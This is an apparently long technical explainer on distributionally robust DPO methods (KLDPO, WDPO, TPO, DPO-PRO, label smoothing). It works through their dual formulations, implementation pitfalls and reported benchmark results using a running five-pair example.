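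For chi-squared, let (t)₊ be t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. For any number η,

Σ qᵢℓᵢ ≤ η + Σ qᵢ(ℓᵢ − η)₊ ≤ η + √(n Σ qᵢ²) · √(mean of (ℓ − η)₊²)

The second step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Since n Σ qᵢ² equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, the worst case is

worst-case loss = infimum over η of η + √[(1 + ρ) · mean of (ℓ − η)₊²]

and the weights are proportional to (ℓᵢ − η)₊ at the minimizing η. Pairs with a loss below η get zero weight, and above it the weight grows in proportion to ℓᵢ − η. With the factor of ½ that Mandal and colleagues put in the divergence, 1 + ρ becomes 1 + 2ρ.

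Sahu and Wells find η by sorting the losses and searching in one dimension, which takes negligible time compared with running a language model. Their printed formula needs correcting before use, because it has 2ρ where their definition of the divergence requires 1 + ρ. For any radius ρ below 0.5, the printed version has no minimum because it falls without limit as η decreases.

At small radii no search is necessary. As long as every weight stays positive,

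qᵢ = (1/n) · [1 + √(ρ/variance) · (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)]

and the worst-case loss is exactly the mean loss plus √(ρ · variance). For the five pairs this holds up to ρ = 1.56.

The next table compares the three balls, each just large enough to contain the first section's example distribution, which doubles the weight of the fifth pair. The last column repeats the KL weights at τ = 1.

| Pair | Loss | KL, ρ = 0.105 | Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | Chi-squared, ρ = 0.25 | KL, ρ = 0.40 |
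|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 2.127 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Worst-case loss | | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.42 |

If the radii are large enough to let a group grow from 10% to 50% of the data, the fifth pair gets 0.66 of the weight under KL, 0.60 under total variation and 0.71 under chi-squared. All three rules give more weight to high-loss pairs, but the code for *Dr. DPO* gives them less because it reverses the signs in the KL formula, computing −β′ log[mean of exp(−ℓ/β′)].

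### The combined effect on the gradient

A robust weight multiplies the factor σ(−M), through which ordinary DPO already favors badly ranked pairs. At τ = 1 the KL weights are proportional to 1/σ(M), and the product is

σ(−M)/σ(M) = exp(−M)

For the five pairs, the fifth pair's share of these factors rises from 48% under ordinary DPO to 83%. (The actual gradients also depend on the texts, which may pull the parameters in similar or opposing directions.)

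The two methods differ most on pairs with very negative margins. In ordinary DPO, σ(−M) can't exceed 1, so a pair has hardly more influence at a margin of −10 than at −4. With KL weights at τ = 1, each further drop of 2 in the margin multiplies the pair's influence relative to the others by 7.4. Minimizing τ log[mean of exp(ℓ/τ)] at τ = 1 is equivalent to minimizing the mean of exp(−M). This is the exponential loss that the classification algorithm AdaBoost minimizes, and AdaBoost is well known to be sensitive to wrong labels. Chi-squared weights are milder, since they grow only linearly with the loss.

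### Small batches

Computing exact worst-case weights would require the loss of every pair in the dataset at every step. In practice, these methods compute weights within a minibatch, which weakens the protection. For the same five pairs and a total-variation radius of 0.2, the only possible weight in a batch of one is 1, so the robust loss averages 0.66 over all batches, the same as the ordinary loss. In a batch of two, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, and the robust loss averages 0.85. It reaches 1.08 only when the batch contains all five pairs.

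The gap arises because most small batches don't contain the hardest pairs, and because the weights in every batch sum to 1. A batch of easy pairs therefore contributes as much total weight as a batch of hard ones. If a batch holds only the first two pairs, the second gets a weight of 0.7 even though the policy ranks it correctly with 88% confidence. Mandal and colleagues prove that the gap is at most of order √(log n/n) for batches of n pairs. Increasing n from 64 to 4,096 reduces this bound by a factor of 5.7.

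Small batches can also make the weights too extreme, since one pair gets all the weight once the radius reaches log n, where n is the size of the batch, not the dataset. For a batch of two, that radius is 0.69. Xu and colleagues dismiss this case in their theory because it almost never arises at a reasonable radius in a large population, but it can easily arise within one worker's share of a batch.

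Xu and colleagues used batches of 64 for GPT-2 and 128 for Llama models. Their GPT-2 runs used one GPU and two accumulation steps, meaning the GPU processed each batch in two parts and added up the gradients. Gathering losses across workers doesn't combine them across these steps, so each half of the batch gets its own weights unless the code computes all 64 losses first. It can do so in a first pass without gradients, which takes extra computation. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) also uses a minibatch ambiguity set, but outside DPO. It builds the set from an f-divergence, the family that includes KL, total variation and chi-squared, to make multi-step reasoning less sensitive to small changes in wording, format or language.

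### Fixing the temperature or fixing the radius

Xu and colleagues' theory assumes a fixed ρ, whereas their algorithm fixes τ. For a given set of losses, each τ corresponds to one ρ, but that ρ changes as the losses change during training.

With fixed τ, the implied radius is approximately variance/(2τ²) when the losses are close together. At the start of training every loss is 0.693, so the weights are equal and the radius is zero. The radius grows as the losses spread out. With fixed ρ, τ shrinks when the losses are close together, so small differences in loss produce large differences in weight. If the five margins were a tenth of their present size, as they might be early in training, a fixed τ of 1 would give the fifth pair a weight of 0.23 and imply a radius of about 0.004. A fixed ρ of 0.40 would still give that pair a weight of 0.58, with τ at about 0.095.

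Fixed τ therefore makes training close to ordinary DPO at first and more robust later. If a few pairs keep getting worse while the rest improve, the radius can also grow far larger than intended. Fixed ρ keeps the ambiguity set the same throughout, which is necessary for claims such as "the set contains the expected shift", but it reacts strongly to early differences that may be mostly noise. Holding ρ fixed takes little extra work, because the KL divergence falls steadily as τ rises, and a few rounds of bisection find the right temperature. Those who fix τ can at least record the implied KL divergence at each step. The effect of τ also depends on β, which affects how far apart the losses are. At τ = 0.1 the fifth pair would have nearly all the weight, but Xu and colleagues used temperatures that low on Llama models with β = 0.01, which brings the losses much closer together for the same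 log-ratio gaps.

### Signs that a few pairs dominate

DRO is prone to unstable training with other kinds of models too, and outliers are one direct cause. The most useful number to watch is the effective sample size, 1/Σ qᵢ², which is n when all weights are equal and 1 when one pair has all the weight. For the five pairs, it is 4.0 with the chi-squared weights in the table and 2.5 with the KL weights at τ = 1. It equals n/(1 + chi-squared divergence), so a chi-squared radius sets a minimum for it. With total variation, one pair always has a weight of at least ρ, so the effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ². At ρ = 0.2, that limit is 25 pairs however large the batch, and a batch of 64 has an effective sample size of only 17.

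Several signs suggest that training has collapsed onto a few pairs:

- The effective sample size is well below what the expected shift requires. The shift from 10% to 50% has a chi-squared divergence of 1.78, which leaves 36% of the batch. A run at 5% is preparing for something far more extreme.
- The KL divergence of the weights is close to log n for the batch, or a single weight is close to 1.
- The effective sample size is low after multiplying each weight by σ(−M) and rescaling. For the five pairs this version is 3.0 under ordinary DPO and 1.4 under KL at τ = 1, so the plain figure of 2.5 understates the concentration.
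- The gradient norm jumps from batch to batch, depending on whether one of the dominant pairs is present.
- The ordinary, unweighted loss on held-out pairs rises while the robust training loss falls.
- The same pairs have the highest weights in every epoch. There are usually few enough of them to read, and reading them may reveal reversed labels, truncated responses or duplicates.

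## Moving the data with a Wasserstein ball, and the choice of distance between responses

Unlike the three reweighting balls, a Wasserstein ball lets the recorded examples themselves change. In the worst case, each example keeps its weight of 1/n and moves to a nearby example with a higher loss, or splits its weight among several.

### The dual problem

Let ℓ(z) be the loss on an example z, and take the standard Wasserstein distance of order p with ground metric d. Any distribution Q in the ball has a transport plan whose average value of d^p is at most ρ^p. As with the KL ball, adding λ times the unspent budget gives an upper bound for every λ ≥ 0:

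average loss under Q ≤ λρ^p + average over recorded zᵢ of: max over z of [ℓ(z) − λ d(z, zᵢ)^p]

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) show in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* that the lowest of these bounds is exact when the loss grows no faster than d^p. The worst-case loss then equals the minimum of the right-hand side over λ.

λ acts as a price on distance. Each example moves to the point where its loss, less the cost of getting there, is largest. At a high price the examples stay where they are, and at the optimal price they normally use up the budget. The temperature plays a similar role in a KL ball, but there the inner problem has a closed form. Here it is a search over every possible text, once per example, and practical methods have to approximate it.

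### From moving examples to a gradient penalty

Suppose that examples are points in a vector space, d is Euclidean distance and p = 2. A small move δ changes the loss on example i by about gᵢ·δ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the example, not the model's parameters. The best move is δ = gᵢ/(2λ), which gains ‖gᵢ‖²/(4λ) after paying for the distance. Let G be the root mean square of the norms ‖gᵢ‖. The bound becomes

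mean loss + λρ² + G²/(4λ)

which is lowest at λ = G/(2ρ), where it equals mean loss + ρG. This is the objective of WDPO, the Wasserstein method of Xu and colleagues. Each example moves a distance of ρ‖gᵢ‖/G, so the examples with the steepest loss move farthest.

For DPO, ‖gᵢ‖ is σ(−M) times the norm of the margin's gradient. If the margin's gradient has norm 1 for all five pairs in the running example, the values of ‖gᵢ‖ are 0.05, 0.12, 0.27, 0.50 and 0.88, and G is 0.47. A radius of 0.1 adds 0.047 to the mean loss of 0.662. The fifth pair moves by 0.19 and the first by 0.01.

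The suspicious fifth pair accounts for 70% of G², so this penalty also concentrates on it. But training can reduce the penalty either by raising the pair's margin or by making the margin less sensitive to the input. When a pair is very badly misranked, σ(−M) is almost flat, so the penalty barely pushes the margin up and mostly pushes its sensitivity down. This should do less damage on a mislabeled pair than KL weights, which keep growing as the margin falls.

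For a linear classifier with logistic loss, Gao and colleagues prove that the worst-case mean loss over an order-1 Wasserstein ball equals the mean loss on the data plus the radius ρ times the norm of the classifier's weights, at any radius. A log-linear policy, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features apart from a normalizing term, has a DPO margin of β(θ − θ_ref)·v, where v is the difference between the two responses' features. If v may move anywhere, the penalty is ρβ‖θ − θ_ref‖, so robustness to moved examples amounts to a second pull toward the reference policy, in addition to the one already in DPO.

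### The radius has to be small

Outside such special cases, the penalty is only a first-order approximation. Gao and colleagues prove that its error shrinks faster than the radius as the radius goes to zero. Xu and colleagues rely on the published version of that work, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2022), and state the result for a radius that shrinks like 1/√n, with an error of order 1/n.

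A shrinking radius is the right choice for sampling error. An average over n examples typically differs from the population average by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows that a radius of about this order is enough. With high probability, the worst-case loss is then at least the true loss for every candidate model at once, up to a remainder of order 1/n. Unlike an older guarantee, this one doesn't require the ball to contain the true distribution, which would take a radius of order n^(−1/d) in d dimensions (for d above 2). With 10,000 examples and the 768 dimensions of a GPT-2 token embedding, 1/√n is 0.01 and n^(−1/d) is 0.99.

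The difference between the training and deployment populations doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. If 30% of prompts move a distance of 0.3, as in the earlier translation example, the order-2 distance is √(0.3 × 0.09) ≈ 0.16 for any n. The theorem that justifies the penalty applies to balls whose radius shrinks like 1/√n, which falls from 0.01 to 0.001 as n grows from 10,000 to a million. These balls soon become too small to include the shift.

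Holding the radius at 0.16 is still possible, but it needs a different justification. Gao shows that at any radius ρ, the penalty differs from the true increase in loss by at most ħρ², where ħ bounds how fast the gradient changes as an example moves. In the five-pair example with linear margins of slope 1, ħ is at most ¼. Even at a radius of 1, the penalty is 0.47 and the exact increase is 0.54. Language models are much less linear in their inputs, and this argument gives no guarantee for them without a usable bound on ħ. WDPO's protection against a fixed shift therefore has to be judged mostly by experiment.

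### WDPO in code

On paper, each training step computes the DPO loss and the gradient of each pair's loss with respect to its input, adds ρ₀G to the loss, and updates the policy. The penalty ρ₀G comes from a theorem that uses the standard Wasserstein distance, so ρ₀ is a radius measured in that distance, unlike the ρ in Xu and colleagues' definition of the ball. The implementation differs from this procedure in several ways.

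Tokens are integers, so one can't differentiate with respect to them. Xu and colleagues instead take the gradient at the output of the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. The update then requires differentiating a gradient, which they list as a limitation. They ran WDPO on models of up to 3 billion parameters, but at 8 billion they ran only KLDPO, citing limited computing resources.

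The margin depends on the input through both π and π_ref. The two are identical at the start of training, so the margin and its gradient with respect to the input are zero for every input. But DPO code usually computes the reference log-probabilities without tracking gradients. If WDPO is built on such code, its penalty measures the sensitivity of the policy alone and is positive from the first step. A simple test is to compute the penalty before training, when it should be zero.

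The largest change is to the penalty itself. As with KLDPO, Xu and colleagues found that averages over one worker's few pairs were noisy. They replaced the root mean square with the square, which they justify as an upper bound because √x < x for x > 1:

loss on pair i + ρ₀‖gᵢ‖²

The replacement is an upper bound only when the mean squared gradient G² exceeds 1. In the five-pair example, G² is 0.22, and the replacement is less than half of the penalty it is meant to bound. With β = 0.01, the value in the Llama runs, a pair with zero margin has a gradient norm above 1 only if its log-ratio gap changes by more than 200 per unit of embedding distance. Whether that happens depends on the scale of the embeddings, so it's worth logging G².

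The dual problem gives a better justification for the square. With λ fixed, the approximate worst case is the mean loss plus G²/(4λ) plus a constant, which is the implemented objective with λ = 1/(4ρ₀). WDPO as implemented therefore fixes λ, the penalty on distance, and lets the radius vary, much as KLDPO fixes the temperature. The implied radius is 2ρ₀G, which shrinks as training flattens the loss. At ρ₀ = 0.005, λ is 50, and the implied radius is about 0.0047 with G = 0.47 but would be 0.0001 if G were 0.01.

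A fixed radius is possible without much noise. The gradient of ρG with respect to the model's parameters is ρ/(2G) times the gradient of G², so an implementation only has to gather the squared norms from all workers, compute G over the full batch, treat it as a constant, and give each pair the penalty ρ‖gᵢ‖²/(2G).

### What a small move in embedding space means

Most points near a token's embedding are not the embedding of any token. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured how far each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a small language model, lies from its nearest neighbor, taking the largest difference in any coordinate as the distance. The median was 0.106, and the closest two tokens were 0.030 apart. Euclidean distance is never smaller than this measure, so a Euclidean move of 0.01 couldn't turn any token's embedding in that model into another's. Embedding scales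 differ between models, but repeating the measurement takes little compute, and one can compare the result with the implied radius 2ρ₀G.

*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) investigated the same question by mapping each perturbed embedding back to the most similar token. The perturbations changed the model's representations considerably, but the recovered tokens stayed the same. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that in models that add noise to embeddings, small perturbations can also cause disproportionately large changes in meaning.

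A response token enters the DPO loss both as context for later tokens and as a token whose probability the model computes. The embedding gradient captures only the first role. Moving a response in embedding space changes the context but not the scored tokens, so it doesn't produce a different response. It also can't insert or delete tokens, because the number of tokens stays fixed.

The penalty may still help with real rewording, though this has to be measured. A policy whose margin is steady in all directions around a word may also be steady when a synonym replaces the word. In a synonym-substitution test by Jian and Yang, WDPO was about two points more accurate than DPO on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and level with it on a Llama model with 1 billion.

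### How TPO perturbs the prompt

TPO avoids the problem with responses by keeping them fixed. Its ground cost between two examples is half the squared distance between their prompt embeddings if the responses are identical, and infinite otherwise. With the price γ fixed in advance, the loss on each pair becomes

max over δ of: loss at prompt embedding h + δ, minus (γ/2)‖δ‖²

TPO searches for δ directly, without the first-order approximation. The loss inside the maximum also includes a term for possible label reversals. For each pair in a minibatch, the algorithm starts at δ = 0 and takes K gradient ascent steps on this expression, projecting δ back into the region ‖δ‖² ≤ 2ρ after each step. It then updates the group shares, and updates the policy with every δ held fixed.

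If the loss were linear in δ with gradient g, the search would converge to g/γ. With step size η, K steps would cover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηγ)^K of the distance to that point. For γ = 10 and η = 0.05, three steps would cover 88%. If ηγ is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, and only the projection stops δ from growing.

TPO needs K extra gradient computations for every policy update, but no second derivatives. Its distance penalty is comparable with WDPO's, since γ = 100 in TPO penalizes each unit of squared distance as much as ρ₀ = 0.005 does in WDPO.

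Three details affect what a run of TPO protects against:

- The limit on δ applies to each pair, whereas the Wasserstein radius limits an average. In the true worst case, a few pairs can use budget that the others leave. With an exact search and no limit per pair, any fixed γ would give an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The limit and the approximate search both lower the result, so TPO's training loss is not a certified bound.
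- The objective for each group includes the constant γρ. This has no effect on a group's own gradient, but the group shares depend on it. If one group has a larger γρ than the others, it gains weight even when its loss is no higher.
- If h consists of all the prompt's token embeddings, long prompts get less protection per token. A total move of 0.1, spread evenly over 100 tokens, moves each token by 0.01.

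### Two distances, two worst cases

Suppose the training set is a single pair. The prompt is "Which houseplants are safe for cats?", the preferred response lists harmless plants, and the other lists poisonous ones. The policy's margin is 2, so the loss is 0.127. There are two ways to change the prompt:

| Changed prompt | Margin | Loss | Word-edit distance | Semantic distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
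| Which houseplants are not safe for cats? | −2 | 2.127 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| What greenery can I keep around my kitten? | 0 | 0.693 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The word-edit distance is 0.1 for each word inserted, deleted or replaced. The semantic distances are invented, but they are ordered as a good measure of meaning would order them. The example uses an order-1 ball with a radius of 0.1, and the label moves with the prompt.

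Under word-edit distance, the worst case is the prompt with "not" inserted, which raises the loss to 2.127. Under semantic distance, moving all the weight to the negated question would take eight times the budget. Moving an eighth of the weight there is possible and gives an average loss of 0.377. The worst case is instead to move all the weight to the paraphrase, which is within the budget and gives a loss of 0.693. WDPO and TPO can produce neither prompt, because both prompts are longer than the original.

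The two worst cases also affect training differently. Training on the paraphrase is useful because a list of harmless plants is still the better answer. Inserting "not" makes the recorded preference wrong, so the policy's negative margin is correct. Minimizing the loss in that case would train the policy to ignore the word.

The ground cost should therefore be low only for changes that would not alter the judge's preference. Zhu and colleagues list a misspecified ground cost among the choices that can make optimal-transport methods fail. For preference pairs, the most common misspecification is probably assigning a low cost to changes that do alter the preference.

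### Distances designed for text

*CERT-ED* (2024) certifies text classifiers against a limited number of edits. It criticizes an earlier method that limits how far word vectors move and how far words shift position, because those limits don't correspond directly to limits on edits. For example, inserting one word at the start of a 50-word prompt is a single edit but shifts all 50 words.

Two copies of the same text can also have different embeddings, even though the edit distance between them is zero. A tokenizer normally splits a text in one standard way, but the same characters can be split in other ways. Wolf and Kudriashov (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, note that models can behave differently on these other splits, and that adversarial splits can get around safety training. They trained models from three families to respond consistently to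 different splits of a prompt, which made the models more robust to adversarial splits but reduced some benchmark accuracy. They also prove that changing only the prompt's split leaves the training optimum unchanged, whereas changing the target text's split makes the target inherently harder to predict. Their objective isn't DPO, but the result is a point in favor of moving prompts and leaving responses alone, as TPO does.

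Treating two tokenizations of the same text as identical gives a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero between different examples. Sahu and Wells allow this in their definition of the Wasserstein distance. Examples can then move within a zero-distance class without using any of the radius, so a radius of zero no longer recovers ordinary DPO. This is desirable for tokenizations but risky for sentence embeddings, which may put a question and its negation very close together.

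*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) relies less on wording. It describes a population as a distribution over hidden reward functions and defines its ground metric separately for each prompt.

Edit distance and semantic distance provide no gradient for moving from one text to another, so using them in DPO means searching over actual texts. Before training, one could generate ten rewordings of each prompt, score each by its loss minus λ times its distance, and train on the one with the highest score. The reference log-probabilities only need to be computed once. The search can miss worse rewordings that nobody generated, so it can underestimate the worst case. But every example it finds is readable, and a judge can check whether the recorded preference still holds.

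| Ground cost | Cheap changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between token embeddings (WDPO) | Slight shifts of prompt and response vectors | Most shifts match no text; length can't change |
| Half the squared distance between prompt embeddings, infinite for new responses (TPO) | Slight shifts of prompt vectors | The same, and no protection against new responses |
| Edit distance | Typos, single words | "Not" is cheap and paraphrases are expensive |
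| Sentence-level semantic distance | Paraphrases, perhaps translations | Only as good as the model that measures meaning |

### The price of reversing a label

A ground metric over preference pairs also has to set a price for reversing the label. The usual choice in classification is to add a constant:

d = distance between the inputs + κ if the labels differ

*Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) uses this form, as does the tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) for binary labels. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) forbids reversals, which amounts to an infinite κ. Gao and colleagues also use an infinite κ for classification. They defend it for tasks such as image recognition where the labels are correct, but preference labels are rarely that reliable.

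WDPO also has an infinite κ, although its definition suggests a finite one. Xu and colleagues include the label in the distribution at the center of their Wasserstein ball, but their penalty uses the gradient with respect to embeddings, which has no component for the label. The penalty therefore covers changes in the text, while the paper's main motivation is change in people's preferences. Any improvement under changed preferences must be indirect, for instance because a smoother policy overfits less.

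With a finite κ, the worst case divides its budget according to how much each change raises the loss per unit of distance. Reversing a label raises the loss by exactly the margin M, or M/κ per unit, while a slight rewording raises it by ‖g‖ per unit. For the first of the five pairs, these rates are 3/κ and 0.05, so reversal gains more unless κ is above 63. For the fifth pair, reversal would lower the loss. When κ is small, the worst case therefore mostly reverses the labels the policy is most confident about and leaves the wording alone.

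One way to choose κ is to take two shifts that seem equally plausible and give them the same transport cost. For example, if reversing 5% of labels seems as plausible as an average wording change of 0.1, then κ = 2 gives both a cost of 0.1. A single radius of 0.1 would then allow either shift in full, or any mixture with the same total cost, but not both in full. Separate radii for prompts and labels, as in TPO, make κ unnecessary.

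## Limiting the uncertainty to the preference labels

Some methods let only the label probability P(s | x, y₁, y₂) vary. Every prompt and response pair stays as recorded and keeps its weight of 1/n, whereas reweighting changes how much each pair counts and a Wasserstein ball allows the examples themselves to change.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* gives two reasons for limiting the uncertainty to the preference labels. The first is that a worst case over whole examples can be too conservative. It can put its weight on prompts or responses that rarely occur, and training then gives up performance on common ones. Developers also have some control over prompts and responses, and can keep replacing them in iterative DPO, which collects new pairs as the policy changes. They have less control over the preference judgments, because annotators make mistakes and contradict themselves,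 and the language models and reward models that often replace them also make errors. The second reason is computational, since finding the worst-case label probability of a single pair takes one line of algebra.

The first reason holds only if prompts stay the same. An uncertainty set that covers only labels gives no protection against changes in the prompts, such as the fall in the share of English prompts on Chatbot Arena.

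### The worst-case label in DPO-PRO

Kim and colleagues call their method DPO-PRO. Let q be the estimated probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂, and let M be the policy's margin for y₁ over y₂. If the true probability is p, the average loss on the pair is

p · log(1 + exp(−M)) + (1 − p) · log(1 + exp(M))

The second logarithm exceeds the first by M, so the loss is linear in p with slope −M. The worst case is therefore the smallest p in the ambiguity set if the policy favors y₁, and the largest p if it favors y₂.

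DPO-PRO uses a chi-squared ball around q. For two outcomes, the divergence (without the factor of ½) is

(p − q)²/q + (p − q)²/(1 − q) = (p − q)²/[q(1 − q)]

A radius of ρ therefore lets p differ from q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), within the limits of 0 and 1. For q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.04, the shift is √(0.04 × 0.16) = 0.08. The worst case is 0.72 if the policy favors y₁ and 0.88 if it favors y₂. Substituting the worst case into the loss gives

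robust loss = DPO loss at probability q + √(ρq(1 − q)) · |M|

as long as p stays between 0 and 1. At M = 2, the penalty in this example is 0.16, and the loss rises from 0.527 to 0.687.

The penalty discourages confidence in either direction, most strongly when judges are evenly divided. For q = 0.8, the loss without the penalty is lowest when σ(M) = q, which is a margin of 1.39. With the penalty, it is lowest when σ(M) = 0.72, which is a margin of 0.94. If the allowed range of p includes 0.5, the best margin is zero, the same margin the policy had before training. This happens for q between about 0.40 and 0.60 at ρ = 0.04, and between about 0.35 and 0.65 at ρ = 0.1.

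DPO-PRO uses the same four log-probabilities as DPO, plus a square root. As in KLDPO, the gradient treats the worst case as a constant. But the worst case for one pair doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, so the gradient is correct on average at any batch size, and workers don't need to exchange losses. A KL ball would also work, with a few steps of root-finding in place of the square root.

### Why the method needs soft labels

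At q = 1 the allowed shift is zero, so the ambiguity set is a single point. On ordinary binary labels, DPO-PRO is therefore just DPO. (The divergence itself has a zero denominator there, so Kim and colleagues rewrite the constraint as (p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q).)

Soft labels can come from several annotators' votes on the same pair. They can also come from a language model judge, by averaging its verdicts over repeated queries, asking it for a numerical preference, or reading off the probability it assigns to each verdict. With a reward model, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the two responses' scores into a preference probability.

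The protection a pair gets depends on how good this estimate is. If 90% of judges prefer y₁, ten votes will be unanimous 35% of the time, and DPO-PRO then treats the pair as certain. Systematic bias is a bigger problem. If a judge model is biased toward long answers and gives one a 0.99 probability of being preferred, the worst case at ρ = 0.04 lowers this only to 0.97. DPO-PRO mainly guards against overconfidence on pairs with uncertain labels, and does little when the judge gives the worse answer a high probability.

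### How DPO-PRO performed

The main experiment uses UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs, and Phi-3-mini, a small language model. Kim and colleagues treated the preferences of a reward model, Eurus-7B, as the true preferences q*. They trained on the probabilities (1 − α)q* + α(1 − q*), where α is the chance that a preference is reversed. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which Eurus-7B scored the trained model's response above the dataset's preferred one.

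| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

In Kim and colleagues' results, DPO and Dr. DPO both beat all three versions of DPO-PRO on the reward-model metrics at α = 0.3, although they write that DPO-PRO wins on these metrics at every noise level. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, Dr. DPO was best at α = 0 and 0.3, and DPO-PRO was ahead only at 0.6.

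Setting α = 0.6 is an odd test of robustness because the labels favor the worse response whenever there is a true preference. The training probability is 0.6 − 0.2q*, so a response that truly wins 90% of the time gets a label of 0.42. The labels never favor the worse response by more than 60 to 40, and at ρ = 0.1 the best margin is zero for all of them. The robust loss therefore discourages the model from learning any preference, which is better than learning the preferences backwards. The results table has no row for the model before preference training, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from leaving the model unchanged.

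The second experiment comes from public health. ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit, sends health messages to mothers by phone and can make only a limited number of live calls. A language model turns an instruction such as "prioritize young and low-income beneficiaries" into a reward function for allocating the calls. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to compare each pair of reward functions ten times, which gave soft labels for 9,500 pairs, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0% of its comparisons with the training data's reward functions, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. At α = 0.3, they won 45.0%, 54.8% and 63.9%. Robustness could explain why DPO-PRO loses less than DPO when the labels get worse, but not why its win rate nearly doubles, so these percentages are probably very noisy.

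### Allowing for a reversed label in TPO

TPO, the method of Jian and Yang, works with binary labels because it limits the total variation distance, which stays finite when Q gives weight to a label that is missing from the data. For each recorded pair, a label radius of ρ allows the opposite label any probability up to ρ. A reversal adds M to the loss, so the worst case uses all of ρ when the margin is positive and none of it otherwise:

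robust loss = log(1 + exp(−M)) + ρ · max(M, 0)

Each pair has its own limit here, whereas in a joint Wasserstein ball all pairs share one budget for reversals.

For positive M the slope of the robust loss is ρ − σ(−M), which is zero at

M = log[(1 − ρ)/ρ]

At ρ = 0.05, the best margin is log 19, or 2.94, and the policy gives the recorded label a probability of 95%. When ρ is 0.5 or more, the best margin is zero. Plain DPO has no finite best margin, because its loss on a recorded pair keeps falling as the margin grows.

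In the five-pair example with ρ = 0.05, the first pair has a margin of 3, slightly above the best value, so training now lowers it a little. The third pair's slope shrinks from 0.27 to 0.22. The suspicious fifth pair has a negative margin, so its slope remains 0.88, and its share of the total rises from 48% to about 53%. If its label is wrong, TPO doesn't slow the policy's learning of that label at first, and only limits how large the pair's margin can eventually become.

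Jian and Yang tested this part of TPO alone, on preference pairs built from a dataset of emotional texts. They simulated a change in preferences by changing the mixture of two reward functions. On a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the label penalty raised average accuracy under this shift from 82.9% to 83.3%, and accuracy on the worst group from 78.2% to 80.0%. Perturbing only the prompts raised average accuracy to 85.0% and worst-group accuracy to 83.0%, even though the shift was in the labels. Without any shift, the label penalty lowered average accuracy from 86.9% to 85.6%.

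They also varied the label radius while keeping the rest of TPO on. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 63.5 at a radius of zero and 65.6 at 0.05, compared with 61.5 for DPO. With 8 billion parameters, the score rose from 77.6 at a radius of zero to 79.6 at 0.005, then fell to 77.5 at 0.01. Most other benchmark scores changed by about a point or less.

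In a separate test, Jian and Yang reversed some training labels. When they chose the pairs at random, rDPO, which corrects for an assumed rate of reversals, did best. When they reversed the labels of the pairs with the largest reward differences, TPO did best once the share of reversed labels was high. They suggest TPO's penalty on large margins may be the reason.

### Label smoothing is nearly the same loss

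Label smoothing is an older technique from classification that replaces a label of 1 with 1 − ε. Eric Mitchell proposed it for DPO in 2023 under the name cDPO. The loss on a pair becomes

(1 − ε) · log(1 + exp(−M)) + ε · log(1 + exp(M)) = log(1 + exp(−M)) + εM

For positive margins and ε = ρ, the smoothed loss equals TPO's and has the same best margin. The two differ only when the margin is negative, meaning that the policy ranks the pair against the recorded label. Smoothing lowers the loss on these pairs because it assumes that a fraction ε of labels are wrong, however the policy ranks them. TPO takes the worst case over every smoothing level from 0 to ρ, which is 0 for a negative margin. On the fifth pair with ε = 0.05, smoothing reduces the slope from 0.88 to 0.83. This helps slightly if the pair is mislabeled, but slows learning slightly if it is hard.

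When only binary labels are available, Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing them before applying DPO-PRO. In the comparison below, c stands for √(ρε(1 − ε)).

| Method | Added to the DPO loss if M > 0 | Added if M < 0 | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0 | None |
| Label smoothing | εM | εM (negative) | log[(1 − ε)/ε] |
| TPO, label part | ρM | 0 | log[(1 − ρ)/ρ] |
| DPO-PRO on smoothed labels | (ε + c)M | (ε − c)M, or 0 if c ≥ ε | log[(1 − ε − c)/(ε + c)] |

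The last two columns assume that ρ in TPO, ε in smoothing, and ε + c in DPO-PRO are below ½. With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.04, DPO-PRO has a best margin of 2.27. At the same ε, c exceeds ε once ρ is above about 0.053, and the loss is then the same as TPO's with a label radius of ε + c.

On binary labels, these methods apply the same small penalty and differ mainly in how it is described. Label smoothing takes one line of code and is the obvious baseline for the label part of TPO, but Jian and Yang don't compare against it.

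### Rankings of more than two responses

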